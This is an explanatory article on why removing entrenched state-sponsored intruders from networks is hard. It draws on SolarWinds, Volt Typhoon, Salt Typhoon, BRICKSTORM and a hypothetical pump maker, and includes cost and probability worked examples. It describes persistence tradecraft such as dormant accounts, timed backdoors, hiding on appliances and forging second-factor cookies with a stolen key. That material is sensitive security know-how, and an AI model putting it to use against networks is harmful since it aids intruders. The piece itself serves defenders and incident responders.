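# Why evicting entrenched state intruders is so hard: SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

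## What eviction means, and the three campaigns in outline

In computer security, eviction means removing an intruder from a network so completely that they would have to break in again to return. Organisations have found this slow, expensive and very hard to confirm when the intruder works for a foreign state.

SolarWinds is the clearest case. In December 2020 the US government learned that intruders, whom it later identified as Russian intelligence, had entered federal networks through a doctored update to Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The victims had more help than most. *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, an emergency directive issued on 13 December by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), required civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software at once and assume that the intruder had planted further means of access. Three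 days later the White House activated a joint group of the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office, with support from the National Security Agency (NSA), according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The following May CISA published step-by-step instructions for evicting the intruder.

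In January 2022, more than a year after the discovery, GAO's auditors still could not report that the intruder had gone. SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* quoted their warning that "the threat actor may have established undiscovered persistent access" in government and company networks. Of the 24 agencies the auditors examined, only nine could say with confidence after the emergency directive whether suspicious activity had taken place on their networks.

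### A small network and its intruder

A hypothetical company of sixty people makes pumps for waterworks. Its staff have laptops, a file server full of drawings, and email accounts with a cloud provider. Three other parts of the network matter more to an intruder.

The identity system establishes who a user is and what that user may open. The pump maker runs Active Directory, Microsoft's identity system for a company's own premises, on a server in the back office. That server holds every account name and a hash of every password, which is a scrambled version used to check logins. When an engineer opens a drawing, the file server relies on Active Directory to identify the engineer. The email provider relies on it too, through an arrangement called a federation trust, in which the provider accepts logins that the pump maker's own servers have verified. Anyone who controls the identity system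 can therefore pass for any employee, both on the company's own network and in the cloud.

An edge device sits between a network and the internet. The pump maker's is a firewall that also lets staff log in from home, so it has to accept connections from anywhere. Anyone who finds a flaw in its software can therefore try to exploit it.

A management platform is a central system from which administrators configure many devices at once. The pump maker's IT manager uses one to install software on the laptops and change settings on the firewall, so the platform stores administrator passwords for the equipment it manages. Orion was one such platform, and federal agencies used it widely to monitor network activity and manage network devices, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022).

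Now suppose that an intruder gets through a flaw in the firewall in March and spends the spring preparing ways back in:

- malware on the file server
- the IT manager's password
- an extra firewall rule that admits traffic from one outside address
- a new account on the management platform, which the intruder has never used

Each of these is a foothold, meaning any way for an intruder to get back into a network. The unused account is also dormant access, because the intruder leaves it alone so that it produces no trace until it is needed. Persistence means keeping access over time, through reboots, patches, password changes and clean-ups. When the pump maker patches its firewall in June, the intruder keeps all four footholds because none of them depends on the original flaw.

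In July security software flags the malware. The company now has to scope the intrusion, which means establishing which systems, accounts and data the intruder has reached. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* recommends following the credentials. Any password found on a compromised machine counts as at risk, and any system that its account then opened counts as compromised. At the pump maker, a few such steps lead from one infected machine to the whole company. The IT manager had logged in to the file server, and the same manager's password opens the management platform, which stores the firewall password.

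The company could unplug the file server that afternoon. That would be containment, which limits what the intruder can do without confirming that every foothold is gone. In this case, three would remain. Eviction means removing all four. Its goal is a clean state, in which the intruder controls no system, credential, setting or piece of code.

A company can remove every foothold from its network without knowing it has done so. If the pump maker finds and removes four footholds, the network looks the same to its IT manager whether or not a fifth remains. GAO's auditors had this problem with the federal agencies, on a much larger scale. In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, CISA's Goldstein wrote only that the instructions would help to "reduce the likelihood that a threat actor retains a foothold". Eviction also doesn't prevent another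 break-in. If someone gets in through a different firewall flaw in August, the IT manager may struggle to tell the new entry from an old foothold that the clean-up missed.

### The three campaigns

**SolarWinds.** Intruders breached the company and added malicious code to several versions of its Orion software. GAO cites the chief executive as dating the breach to as early as January 2019. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, with high confidence. According to the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), the compromise gave the SVR the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. The SVR made fuller use of only a select group of them, which included nine federal agencies according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO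 Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). In that group, the intruders moved from the victims' own servers into their Microsoft cloud accounts, where they could read mail and documents. Their purpose was espionage. Orion was only one of their ways in, and CISA warned organisations that had never used the affected versions not to assume they were safe.

**Volt Typhoon.** The United States and its allies attribute this campaign to a group that works for the Chinese state. They disclosed it on 24 May 2023, alongside a technical report from Microsoft. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates its start to mid-2021, but it is probably older. In February 2024 US agencies reported, in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The confirmed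 victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis or war. They inferred this from how the intruders behaved. Spies would normally have copied documents, but after obtaining working accounts these intruders did little except study the network and renew their access. In one case they moved into a control system, a computer that runs industrial equipment. The campaign continued after its disclosure. In October 2026 Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* reported that the group had used a rotating set of hijacked devices to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks.

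**Salt Typhoon** is a Chinese espionage campaign, public since autumn 2024, that works by breaking into telephone and internet companies. Agencies from thirteen countries described it in NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). They traced the activity back to at least 2021 and linked it to several Chinese companies that supply China's army and Ministry of State Security. They avoided the name Salt Typhoon, a security-industry label that overlaps only partly with what they had observed. The intruders concentrated on the large routers at the core of telecommunications networks, but also entered government, transport, hotel and military networks. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the campaign compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and that its aim was to collect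 phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. According to the thirteen countries' agencies, the stolen data could also let Chinese intelligence track its targets' communications and movements around the world. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported that the US government received a warning four years earlier about the "perilous" state of national telecommunications security.

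China denies responsibility for both Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The agencies' advisories give far more detail on how the intruders operate than on the evidence for who they are, so outsiders cannot fully check the attribution. Defenders can still act, because the footholds they need to remove are the same whoever left them.

### Why the footholds differ

An intruder's goal determines where it is worth keeping access. The SVR wanted to read many officials' mail over a long period, and the most useful capability for that was logging in as any of them. It therefore typically kept its foothold in the identity system, where it could forge the login tokens that cloud services accept in place of a password.

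If the US agencies have read their purpose correctly, Volt Typhoon's operators need access that will still work on some unknown future date. Malware is poorly suited to this because it leaves files on a disk and usually has to communicate with whoever controls it, and defenders have years to notice. The group has relied mainly on real passwords, stealing new ones as old ones expire. An intruder who wants to tap communications also needs to be where the traffic passes. Salt Typhoon's operators changed the settings of routers to keep their access to them.

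Antivirus software could detect only one of the intruder's footholds at the pump maker. An intruder using the stolen password looks like the IT manager at work, and the firewall rule is one line among hundreds of legitimate ones. If the company thought eviction meant deleting malware, it would stop after fixing the first of its four problems.

The kind of foothold a campaign uses tends to match its aim, but not always. Volt Typhoon has occasionally installed remote-control software, and the agencies that investigated Salt Typhoon found that its operators keep several methods of access at once. Defenders who know which campaign they face have a good idea of where to look first, but they still have to check everywhere else.

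### The order of work

The order of steps matters because an intruder can use one foothold to regain another. If the pump maker changes every password while malware on the file server is still recording what people type, the intruder collects the new passwords the same day. CISA therefore told federal agencies to complete every step in the order given, and warned that the work would cut their networks off from the internet for three to five days. Its guidance has three phases: preparation, eviction and the period afterwards. Together they involve seven main tasks.

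1. **Choose the moment.** The defender either watches quietly in order to learn more or cuts off access at once. Salt Typhoon's operators have broken into mail servers and administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed them, so a half-measure can give the investigation away.
2. **Find every foothold.** Investigators scope the intrusion across accounts, computers, cloud services and network equipment, including access that the intruder has never used.
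3. **Take back the identity system.** In CISA's sequence this starts as soon as the network is offline, with a double reset of the account that underpins every Active Directory login. It resumes later with new passwords for everyone and a review of which outside logins the cloud services will trust.
4. **Clean the network devices.** Administrators compare the software on routers and firewalls with the manufacturer's known good copies, reload it where they can, and replace the passwords and keys that control the equipment.
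5. **Rebuild.** Staff wipe and reinstall any computer that the intruder altered. CISA allowed agencies to spare a machine if the intruder had viewed data on it and there was no sign of tampering.
6. **Block the return.** The defender closes the original way in, removes needless connections and privileges, and requires a second proof of identity from administrators. Some of this has to happen before the eviction starts.
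7. **Judge the result.** Technicians verify each step, and senior leaders receive an estimate of the remaining risk before they decide whether to reconnect. Close monitoring continues for weeks afterwards, because, in CISA's words, this intruder "has demonstrated extreme patience with follow-on activity".

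## Choosing the moment: keep watching or cut access at once

In July the pump maker knows about the malware on its file server but not about the intruder's three other footholds. Its IT manager could delete the malware that afternoon. That would stop any theft through the malware, but it would also alert the intruder, who could return using the manager's own password. Alternatively, the company could leave the malware running for a few weeks, trace the intruder's other ways in, and remove everything on the same day, but the intruder would keep copying drawings in the meantime.

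### The case for waiting

In their August 2025 advisory on the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the NSA and its partner agencies leaned towards waiting. These intruders keep several methods of access, so the agencies advised defenders to learn the full extent of the intrusion where possible before taking all the removal measures at once. They warned that a partial response may alert the intruder to the investigation and put a full eviction at risk.

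Removing an intruder in stages gives it time to replace the access it loses. Suppose the pump maker changes the IT manager's password on Monday and deletes the rogue firewall rule on Thursday. In those three days, the intruder could come in through the firewall, log in to the management platform with the unused account and create two more accounts, replacing the two footholds the company removed.

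The agencies also warned that when one organisation starts cleaning up, the intruders may hide their access on other networks and disrupt wider investigations. An organisation that waits suffers all the further theft itself, but other victims share the benefit, so a government may want it to wait longer than it would choose to.

This advice is hard to follow because nobody can tell when scoping is complete. The agencies worded the advice cautiously, writing that full understanding followed by simultaneous removal "may be necessary". A defender who insists on finding every foothold first could wait indefinitely. The intruder can plant new footholds in the meantime, so watching helps only while investigators find them faster than the intruder adds them.

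### Keeping the investigation secret

Waiting also depends on the intruder not noticing the investigation, and Salt Typhoon's operators look for signs of one. According to the NSA and its partners, they have broken into mail servers and administrators' accounts, and used victims' own monitoring tools to watch for changes to router settings. At the pump maker, an email headed "malware on the file server", a meeting invitation or a hurried change to the firewall could give the investigation away.

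The agencies tell organisations to protect the details of their response from this kind of monitoring. In practice, the responders need laptops, phones and email accounts separate from the company's network and identity system, because the intruder may control both. The IT manager should keep using the old account for routine work, since sudden silence would also look odd. Only a handful of people should know, perhaps the managing director, the IT manager, a lawyer and the outside investigators. At a telephone company, the responders should assume the intruder can listen to calls on the network they are investigating.

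The agencies want defenders to record a device's running programs, open network connections and stored files before removing anything. Some of this evidence exists only in working memory and disappears when the device shuts down. These intruders also delete logs, so a running router's memory may hold the only record of where they came from and where they went next.

### The State Department in 2014

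The US State Department tried to surprise its intruders. In November 2014 it shut down its entire unclassified email system for a weekend, and officials called this routine maintenance, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. State Department Suffers Worldwide Email Outage* (2017). A former official later told the Washington Post, in a passage reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *It Took 'Hand to Hand' Cyber Combat*, that the maintenance was a "cover story" meant to keep Russian hackers from learning that the government was about to try to expel them. But by that Sunday, *State Department shuts down email system after suspected hacker attack* (Lee, 2014) reported, a senior official was already describing "activity of concern" in the system.

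In Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017), NSA deputy director Richard Ledgett described about 24 hours in which intruders fought to keep their access. The defenders kept cutting the channels through which the intruders controlled their malware, and the intruders kept opening new ones. Kevin Mandia, who ran the security company FireEye, had seen a change in intruders' behavior at an unnamed US agency in about August 2014. Russian hackers there "knew we were observing them, but didn't go away". Before then, intruders had usually retreated when investigators arrived.

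Ledgett did not name the country or the agency, and he first said the fight took place in 2015. The NSA corrected the year but declined to discuss other details, according to Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017). The link to Russia and the State Department therefore depends on the Post's unnamed officials.

If those officials are right, the defenders had help that no company could expect. An allied intelligence service had broken into the hackers' computers and the security cameras in their workspace. The NSA was also spying on the hackers' tools and could see the hackers preparing their next moves. Schneier (2017) called this ability "very useful" in *Incident Response as "Hand-to-Hand Combat"*.

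The officials cited by the Post said the NSA won. Yet in February 2015 the government still had not removed the intruders, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *State Dept. has yet to clear its computer network of hackers* (Beech, 2015). Each time investigators blocked one of the hackers' tools, the hackers altered it slightly and tried again. In March the State Department took large parts of its email offline again. *State Dept. Shuts Down Email After Cyber Attack* (East Idaho News, 2015), an ABC News report, described this as a "final attempt" to remove the malware. The department restored service on 17 March (Lee, 2015, *State Dept unclassified computer network back online*), four months after the first shutdown.

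Public accounts don't establish why the first attempt fell short, but Ledgett's description suggests one reason. Cutting a control channel leaves the malware in place, so the intruder can reach it through another channel. Defenders could cut channels all day without removing the intruder's foothold. Blocking tools one by one had the same flaw over a longer period.

Delay was also harmful. People familiar with the case told the Journal that the hackers had taken emails about the crisis in Ukraine. According to a CNN report described by Hackett (2015) in *U.S. officials say Russians hacked White House computer system*, investigators believed the hackers had used the State Department breach to get into a White House network.

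### T-Mobile in 2024

T-Mobile cut access within days. Jeff Simon, then its chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive in December 2024 that his staff had been looking for Salt Typhoon's known methods since the summer without finding anything. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that network engineers then noticed unauthorised users running commands on some routers, apparently to map the network.

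Bloomberg published the story of the cable in August 2026, and PhoneArena (2026) summarises it in detail. A router in a California data centre seemed to be communicating with another T-Mobile device, but when staff checked the router, it was switched off. They traced the traffic to a different company's router in Chicago, which someone had disguised as the California router so that it could connect to the T-Mobile device. That device was in a data centre near T-Mobile's headquarters in Bellevue, Washington. Simon and three colleagues went there and cut the device's network cable with scissors.

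According to Simon, the quick cut worked because the intruders had had so little time. T-Mobile found them within a "single-digit number of days" of their first activity. They had tried to reach less than 1% of its routers, all at the edge of its layered network, and had not yet found a way further in. T-Mobile knew how they had got in and had detailed logs of the whole period, which outside specialists also reviewed. Simon contrasted this with carriers where intruders may have spent years. He said it is very difficult for those carriers to discover how the intruders first got in, so it is hard to be confident that they have gone.

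T-Mobile's experience is therefore a weak argument against the agencies' advice. The company could act fast because it had already done most of what they recommend. It believed it knew the extent of the intrusion, and it could close the route in a single step. Cutting a cable also had an advantage over the NSA's countermeasures at the State Department, because an intruder cannot reconnect a cable remotely.

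Cutting access also had drawbacks. T-Mobile later restarted the router in isolation to examine it, but by then it was too late to learn anything about the attackers. The cut may also have warned them. T-Mobile's security chief wrote in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (Simon, 2024) that the company had severed its connection to the other provider's network, which he believed might still be compromised. Any intruders still inside that network could have seen the connection disappear.

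Outsiders can't check much of this, because nearly every public detail comes from T-Mobile, and Simon deliberately withheld the intruders' method so that they wouldn't learn what the company knew. The attribution has also become firmer without any published evidence to explain why. In 2024 Simon could not say whether the attacker was Salt Typhoon or a similar group. *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (TeleSemana, November 2026), which covers T-Mobile's own security report, attributes the attempt to Salt Typhoon. It also notes that the report has too little technical detail for anyone to verify the extent of the attack independently.

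The main points have stayed consistent for two years, and the explanation makes technical sense. But the claim that T-Mobile removed every foothold depends on its logs and on reviewers it has not named. Simon told Cybersecurity Dive he was confident that T-Mobile had evicted the intruders, but added that "what we know could change tomorrow".

### Pressures against waiting

The law may prevent a company from continuing to watch an intruder in secret. Many laws require organisations to report breaches to regulators or to the people affected, and the NSA and its partners remind defenders to comply while planning the order of removal steps. A public filing or a letter to customers will almost certainly alert the intruder, but a confidential report to a regulator need not, as long as the company doesn't send it through the compromised mail server. In the first few days, the pump maker's lawyer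 should find out which duties apply, when each deadline starts to run, and whether the authorities can agree to a delay.

Journalists can end the secrecy sooner. The Wall Street Journal named T-Mobile as a victim on 15 November 2024, and the company confirmed it a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024). Senator Grassley also wrote to T-Mobile that it must explain how the attack happened. Once a discovery is public, defenders lose most of their reason to wait. CISA, for example, gave up any chance of surprise when it publicly ordered Orion disconnected.

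Boards and customers also apply pressure, but more slowly. If the pump maker watches for three weeks, its directors will see a list of the drawings the intruder copied in that time, but not the foothold that a hastier clean-up would have missed. This makes waiting hard to defend afterwards, even when it was right. The managing director should approve the wait in writing at the start, with an end date and a list of events that would trigger cutting access immediately, such as the intruder deleting files.

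The company could also reduce the daily loss without alerting the intruder, for instance by moving its most valuable drawings to another server during a routine upgrade. But an intruder who sees the files disappear may guess the reason.

### A worked decision

The figures in this example are hypothetical. The pump maker estimates that the theft costs it $10,000 a day and that scoping will take 20 days. If a foothold survives the clean-up, further theft and a second eviction will cost $1 million. The company puts the chance of missing a foothold at 60% if it acts today and 20% if it waits. The removal work costs the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

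Acting today has an expected cost of 60% of $1 million, or $600,000. Waiting costs $200,000 in further theft plus 20% of $1 million, for an expected total of $400,000. On these figures, the company should wait. The table shows two variations.

| Situation | Chance of a missed foothold: today / after 20 days | Expected cost of acting today | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder inside since March, theft costs $10,000 a day | 60% / 20% | $600,000 | $400,000 |
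| The same, but theft costs $30,000 a day | 60% / 20% | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| Intruder caught within days, theft costs $10,000 a day | 10% / 5% | $100,000 | $250,000 |

At $10,000 a day, waiting 20 days costs $200,000, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of missing a foothold by more than 20 percentage points. Waiting lowers that chance by 40 points for the intruder who has been inside since March, so it is worthwhile there. But it isn't worthwhile for the intruder caught within days, because the chance of missing a foothold is only 10% to begin with.

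The daily loss can change the answer, but here it would have to more than double, and the company can estimate it roughly from what is on the file server. The chance that early action misses something usually decides the answer, but it is much harder to judge, and nobody can measure it before scoping. The best clues are how long the intruder has been inside, whether the logs go back to the first day, and whether investigators have found the way in. T-Mobile had good answers on all three, while the pump maker has none four months after the break-in, with only one piece of malware to go on.

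Secrecy matters almost as much. Suppose there is an even chance that the intruder notices the investigation during the 20 days and hides, returning the chance of a missed foothold to 60%. The average chance is then 40%, and waiting costs $600,000, the same as acting today. A deadline can also remove the benefit of waiting. If the company has to go public on day ten, when scoping has lowered the chance only to 50%, it will have lost $100,000 to theft and still face an expected loss of $500,000 from a surviving foothold, which again totals $600,000.

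The calculation also depends on the loss being steady. An intruder like Volt Typhoon may take almost nothing for months and then try to shut down a water supply. A utility that finds such an intruder close to its control systems has good reason to disconnect those systems immediately, even if the intruder notices.

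## Finding every foothold, including the ones left unused

The pump maker had to guess its chance of missing a foothold, and whether it should wait depended largely on that guess. With four footholds, the assumed 60% chance of missing at least one corresponds to about an 80% chance of removing each. The 20% chance assumed after three weeks of scoping corresponds to about a 95% chance of removing each. How realistic these figures are depends on what the intruder has planted and how much of it leaves a trace.

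### Why intruders keep spare ways in

An intruder can lose a foothold even when nobody has noticed the break-in, because an administrator patches a server, a disk fails, or an employee leaves and the company closes their account. A spare foothold helps only if it survives the event that removed the first. Ten copies of one malicious program would protect the intruder against a broken laptop, but a single antivirus update could delete all ten. A stolen password would still work after that update, and a rogue firewall rule would still work after the password was changed.

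Intruders mix different kinds of foothold. They may install a second family of malware that shares no code with the first, so that a scanner looking for one doesn't detect the other. They may add a web shell, a small script on a web server that runs commands disguised as ordinary page requests. A web shell doesn't need to send any traffic until the intruder contacts it. They may also create extra accounts, which look like routine administration. Some intruders come in through a supplier, such as an outside IT firm that logs in to maintain its customers' systems. Others put malware on equipment that cannot run security software, such as firewalls and storage devices, or install a backdoor on the server that handles logins.

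Copied passwords and keys are even harder to deal with, because the copies are on the intruder's own computer, where no search of the victim's network will find them. The defender can only work out which passwords and keys the intruder could have copied, and replace them.

### The think tank that the SolarWinds intruders entered three times

The security company Volexity repeatedly removed the same group from one American think tank in late 2019 and 2020. Its account, *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), was published the day after the Orion compromise became public. Volexity called the group Dark Halo, which MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* lists among several early names for the SVR's SolarWinds intruders. The group wanted the email of a few executives, policy experts and IT staff.

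In the first incident, Volexity found multiple tools, backdoors and implants that had kept the intruders hidden for several years. It did not publish how they first got in. After Volexity removed the intruders, they returned through a flaw in the control panel of the think tank's Microsoft Exchange mail server.

Towards the end of that second incident, the intruders opened a mailbox that should have required a second identity check through a service called Duo. The mail server had recorded a correct username and password but no request for the second check, and Duo's logs showed no login attempt. Volexity worked out that the intruders had copied the secret key that the mail server used to communicate with Duo. With the key, they could calculate the contents of a cookie that the server accepted as proof that the second check had been completed.

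Neither deleting malware nor changing passwords would have cancelled that key. The intruders still needed a working password to use it, so Volexity advised victims to replace both the key and their passwords. It also warned against new passwords that resemble the old ones, such as "Summer2020!" after "Spring2020!", since anyone who had stolen the old password could guess the new one.

The third incident came in July 2020, when Volexity noticed suspicious administrative commands on the mail server. The intruders were exporting selected people's mail, packing it into a password-protected archive named like an image file, and downloading it through the think tank's webmail site. They then deleted the record of the export. They had also added their own devices to the list allowed to synchronise certain mailboxes, a settings change that no malware scan would flag.

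Volexity suspected the Orion server but couldn't establish how the intruders had used it. Staff had restarted the affected machines several times before the investigators arrived, which erased the evidence in working memory, and the intruders had wiped logs. Volexity found the explanation five months later, on 13 December, when FireEye described the doctored Orion update and Volexity recognised internet addresses from its own case.

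Volexity's president, Steven Adair, said in BloombergQuint's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* that his staff had fought the group out of a network "only to find them returning because of a new vulnerability". If so, Volexity may have achieved two complete evictions, since the intruders had to break in again each time. We can't tell from the public evidence. Passwords or keys copied in an earlier incident could have made the next one easier, and the return would have looked the same to the victim either way.

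Volexity also found that the group used malware mostly for specific one-off tasks, as a fallback when it lost its other access. A team that hunted only for malware at the think tank would have been looking mainly for the group's backup tools.

### Tools that came to light after the discovery

The SolarWinds victims who began cleaning up in December 2020 worked from an incomplete list of known malware. In March 2021, Microsoft's *GoldMax, GoldFinder, and Sibot* (2021) described three more tools, which the intruders used in some customers' networks in August and September 2020 and may have installed as early as June. The intruders added them after getting in by other means and tailored them to each network. According to Microsoft, the tools escaped initial detection even during incident response.

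GoldMax was a backdoor that let the operators run commands and move files in either direction. It ran as a scheduled task named after software the victim used. It could hide its messages among decoy requests to well-known websites. Its settings file had a different name and encryption key in each copy, so a fingerprint of one victim's file was of little use to another victim.

Sibot was a small script designed to stay on a machine and to download and run whatever program the operators wanted next. It downloaded the program from a legitimate website that the intruders had hacked, using a different site for each victim. The operators could therefore change what ran on the victim's machine by replacing the file on that site. They could also tell the script to delete itself.

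GoldFinder traced the path of a web request from the victim's network to the intruders' server and recorded every proxy or security device that handled it. It didn't give the intruders access, but they could use the results to see where a defender might detect or log their other traffic, including GoldMax's.

A victim that used the published signatures to finish its clean-up in January 2021 could therefore have left a working backdoor behind. Microsoft expected investigators to find more components. In May, Microsoft's *Breaking down NOBELIUM's latest early-stage toolset* (2021) described more tools from the same group, which Microsoft then called NOBELIUM. One of them could download a program and run it entirely in memory, leaving little for investigators to recover.

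GoldMax also had an activation date setting. If the operators set a date, the program would shut itself down whenever it started before then. The setting was off by default in every version Microsoft analysed, but the operators could change it remotely.

### BRICKSTORM

Four years later, investigators found a delayed backdoor that intruders had planted during an incident response. It was a version of BRICKSTORM, malware that Google attributes to suspected Chinese groups and the US and Canadian governments attribute to Chinese state-sponsored ones. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, had worked on since March 2025. The victims included law firms, software providers and technology companies.

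The intruders put BRICKSTORM on appliances, which are devices such as firewalls that a manufacturer sells as closed units. Most security software can't run on appliances, and companies often leave them out of their equipment lists and central logs. The intruders' favourite target was VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual machines (software computers that share one physical server). From vCenter they could copy the virtual machine that held a company's Active Directory and extract its passwords without switching the copy on, so any security software inside the copy never ran.

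The intruders typically did their daily work through one infected appliance and kept two or more others as backups. On some vCenter servers they also left a web shell. In one case they created an administrator account, used it to install BRICKSTORM and then deleted the account, all in less than thirteen minutes. An investigator who later checked the list of accounts would not have seen it.

The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. That average excludes intrusions that nobody has found, including any that are still running.

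The delayed version was set not to contact its operators until a fixed date months in the future. The operators had installed it on a vCenter server after the victim began its investigation, which suggests that they were watching the response. Suppose the pump maker's intruder did the same in July with a timer set for November. The backdoor would send nothing during the 20 days of scoping or the two months after the clean-up, even if the company monitored its network traffic throughout, so quiet weeks after an eviction are weak evidence that it succeeded.

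A timer hides the backdoor's traffic, but the program is still on the disk, and something in the start-up settings still has to launch it. Defenders looking for dormant access therefore need to examine what exists on the network as well as what happens there. They can check each account against a list of current staff, each firewall rule against a documented need, and each appliance's files against the manufacturer's originals. The pump maker's unused account would produce no suspicious logins, but it would appear on a list of accounts that no employee recognised.

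*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (CISA, NSA and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, December 2025) describes one victim's intrusion in detail. On 11 April 2024 the intruders used a web shell on a public-facing web server to enter the network. Within a day they had copied the Active Directory database, found a password belonging to the victim's outside IT provider, and used it to reach vCenter. They also stole cryptographic keys from a login server. BRICKSTORM gave them access until at least 3 September 2025, almost seventeen months later.

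The agencies found that the malware monitors itself and reinstalls from a stored copy if it isn't running properly, so it may return if a defender stops it without deleting that copy. Some implants on other equipment survive a full reset. Two weeks later, the agencies updated their report with three new samples. Two were written in a different programming language, and the agencies published a separate detection rule for that version. Yoder and colleagues had never seen the intruders reuse a sample or control address across victims, so they advised defenders to search for patterns of behaviour.

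Another BRICKSTORM victim had an infected supplier. According to The Hacker News (2026), the intruders had been inside the victim's network for at least 18 months before the first clean-up. They then returned, using a stolen administrator's password for the firewall to give themselves remote access, and installed malware on a storage device. Investigators later found BRICKSTORM on the firewall of the company that managed the victim's IT. The intruders had infected that firewall at around the same time as one of the victim's own systems. Even if the victim had cleaned every machine it owned, the infected supplier would still have had a route into its network.

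### What expired logs hide

Most organisations delete old logs to save space. In many of Mandiant's cases, the intruders had been inside for longer than the logs were kept, so the evidence of how they got in was gone. Even a company that kept its logs for a year would have lost the first four weeks of an average 393-day stay.

Those weeks matter more than most. If the pump maker keeps logs for 90 days and finds the malware on 10 July, its records start on 11 April. They may show the intruder using the IT manager's password in May, but they won't show the March break-in through the firewall or any account that the intruder created in the first few weeks and hasn't used since.

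If investigators don't know how the intruder first got in, they lack a starting point for tracing which machines and passwords the intruder reached next. They may also leave that entry open, or restore a machine from a backup that the intruder had already altered. In the case described in the agencies' report, the data did not show who had planted the web shell, when they did so, or how the intruders first reached the server. The earliest date investigators could establish was 11 April 2024, but the break-in may have been older.

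Defenders can recover some of the missing history from backups and server records. In several cases the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM from a machine, but Mandiant found it in old backup images. Windows servers also keep a separate record of who has connected to them, which often goes back much further than the ordinary event logs. Both sources help with computers that somebody backed up or logged in to, but much less with a firewall that the company never put on its equipment list.

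### The odds of removing everything

If an intruder has k footholds and the defender removes each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of removing all of them is pᵏ. For 20 footholds and a 95% chance of removing each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the intruder will probably still have a way back in.

| Number of footholds | 95% chance of removing each | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
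| 4 | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of removing all 20, the team can afford to miss only about one foothold in 390.

The formula uses the same chance of removal for every foothold, but dormant ones are usually harder to remove. If the team has a 99% chance of removing each of 19 footholds but only a 50% chance of removing the twentieth, an unused account, its chance of removing all 20 falls from 82% to 41%. Extra effort on the other 19 could raise that to 50% at most. The team would do better to spend its time on the kind of foothold it is worst at finding.

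Independence is also a strong assumption. If all 20 footholds were copies of the same malware and one scan either caught them all or missed them all, the chance of removing everything would be 95%, the same as for a single foothold. Extra footholds help the intruder only to the extent that defenders can find some and still miss others, which is a good reason for the intruder to mix malware with passwords, settings and suppliers. In real intrusions, the chance of removing everything falls somewhere between 95% and the figure for fully independent footholds.

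### Estimating what nobody has found

The formula requires the number of footholds, which the defender doesn't know. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and checking how many of the next catch are marked. Two threat-hunting teams can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of footholds in a network.

Suppose the first team finds 12 footholds and the second, working separately, finds 10, of which 8 are on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all footholds, its 10 are two thirds of the total, which is therefore 15. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different footholds, so by this estimate one remains.

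The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the teams had found only 4 footholds in common, they would have found 18 different ones in total, but the estimate would be 30. With numbers this small, chance also affects the estimate a good deal, and an overlap of 7 would have put it at 17.

The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a foothold the first team found than one it missed. In practice, both teams find the easy ones. Suppose there are 10 easy footholds and 10 hard ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any easy one and a 20% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team finds 11, with 8.5 in common, and the formula gives an estimate of about 14. The close agreement between the lists looks reassuring, but the estimate is about six footholds too low.

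A hiding place that neither team can search makes this worse. Suppose the 15 footholds in the first example are all on ordinary computers, and five more are on appliances that neither team can inspect. The teams find the same 14, and the estimate is still 15 because the five on the appliances can't appear on either list. The true total is 20, so six remain instead of one. BRICKSTORM's operators chose hiding places that would produce this error. Copied keys have the same effect, because they aren't on the network for either team to find.

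The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, and it is most useful when it is well above the number of footholds found. If the teams have found 18 footholds and the estimate is 30, they have a good reason to postpone the eviction. An estimate of 15 when they have found 14 means only that they have nearly exhausted the places where both teams can look.

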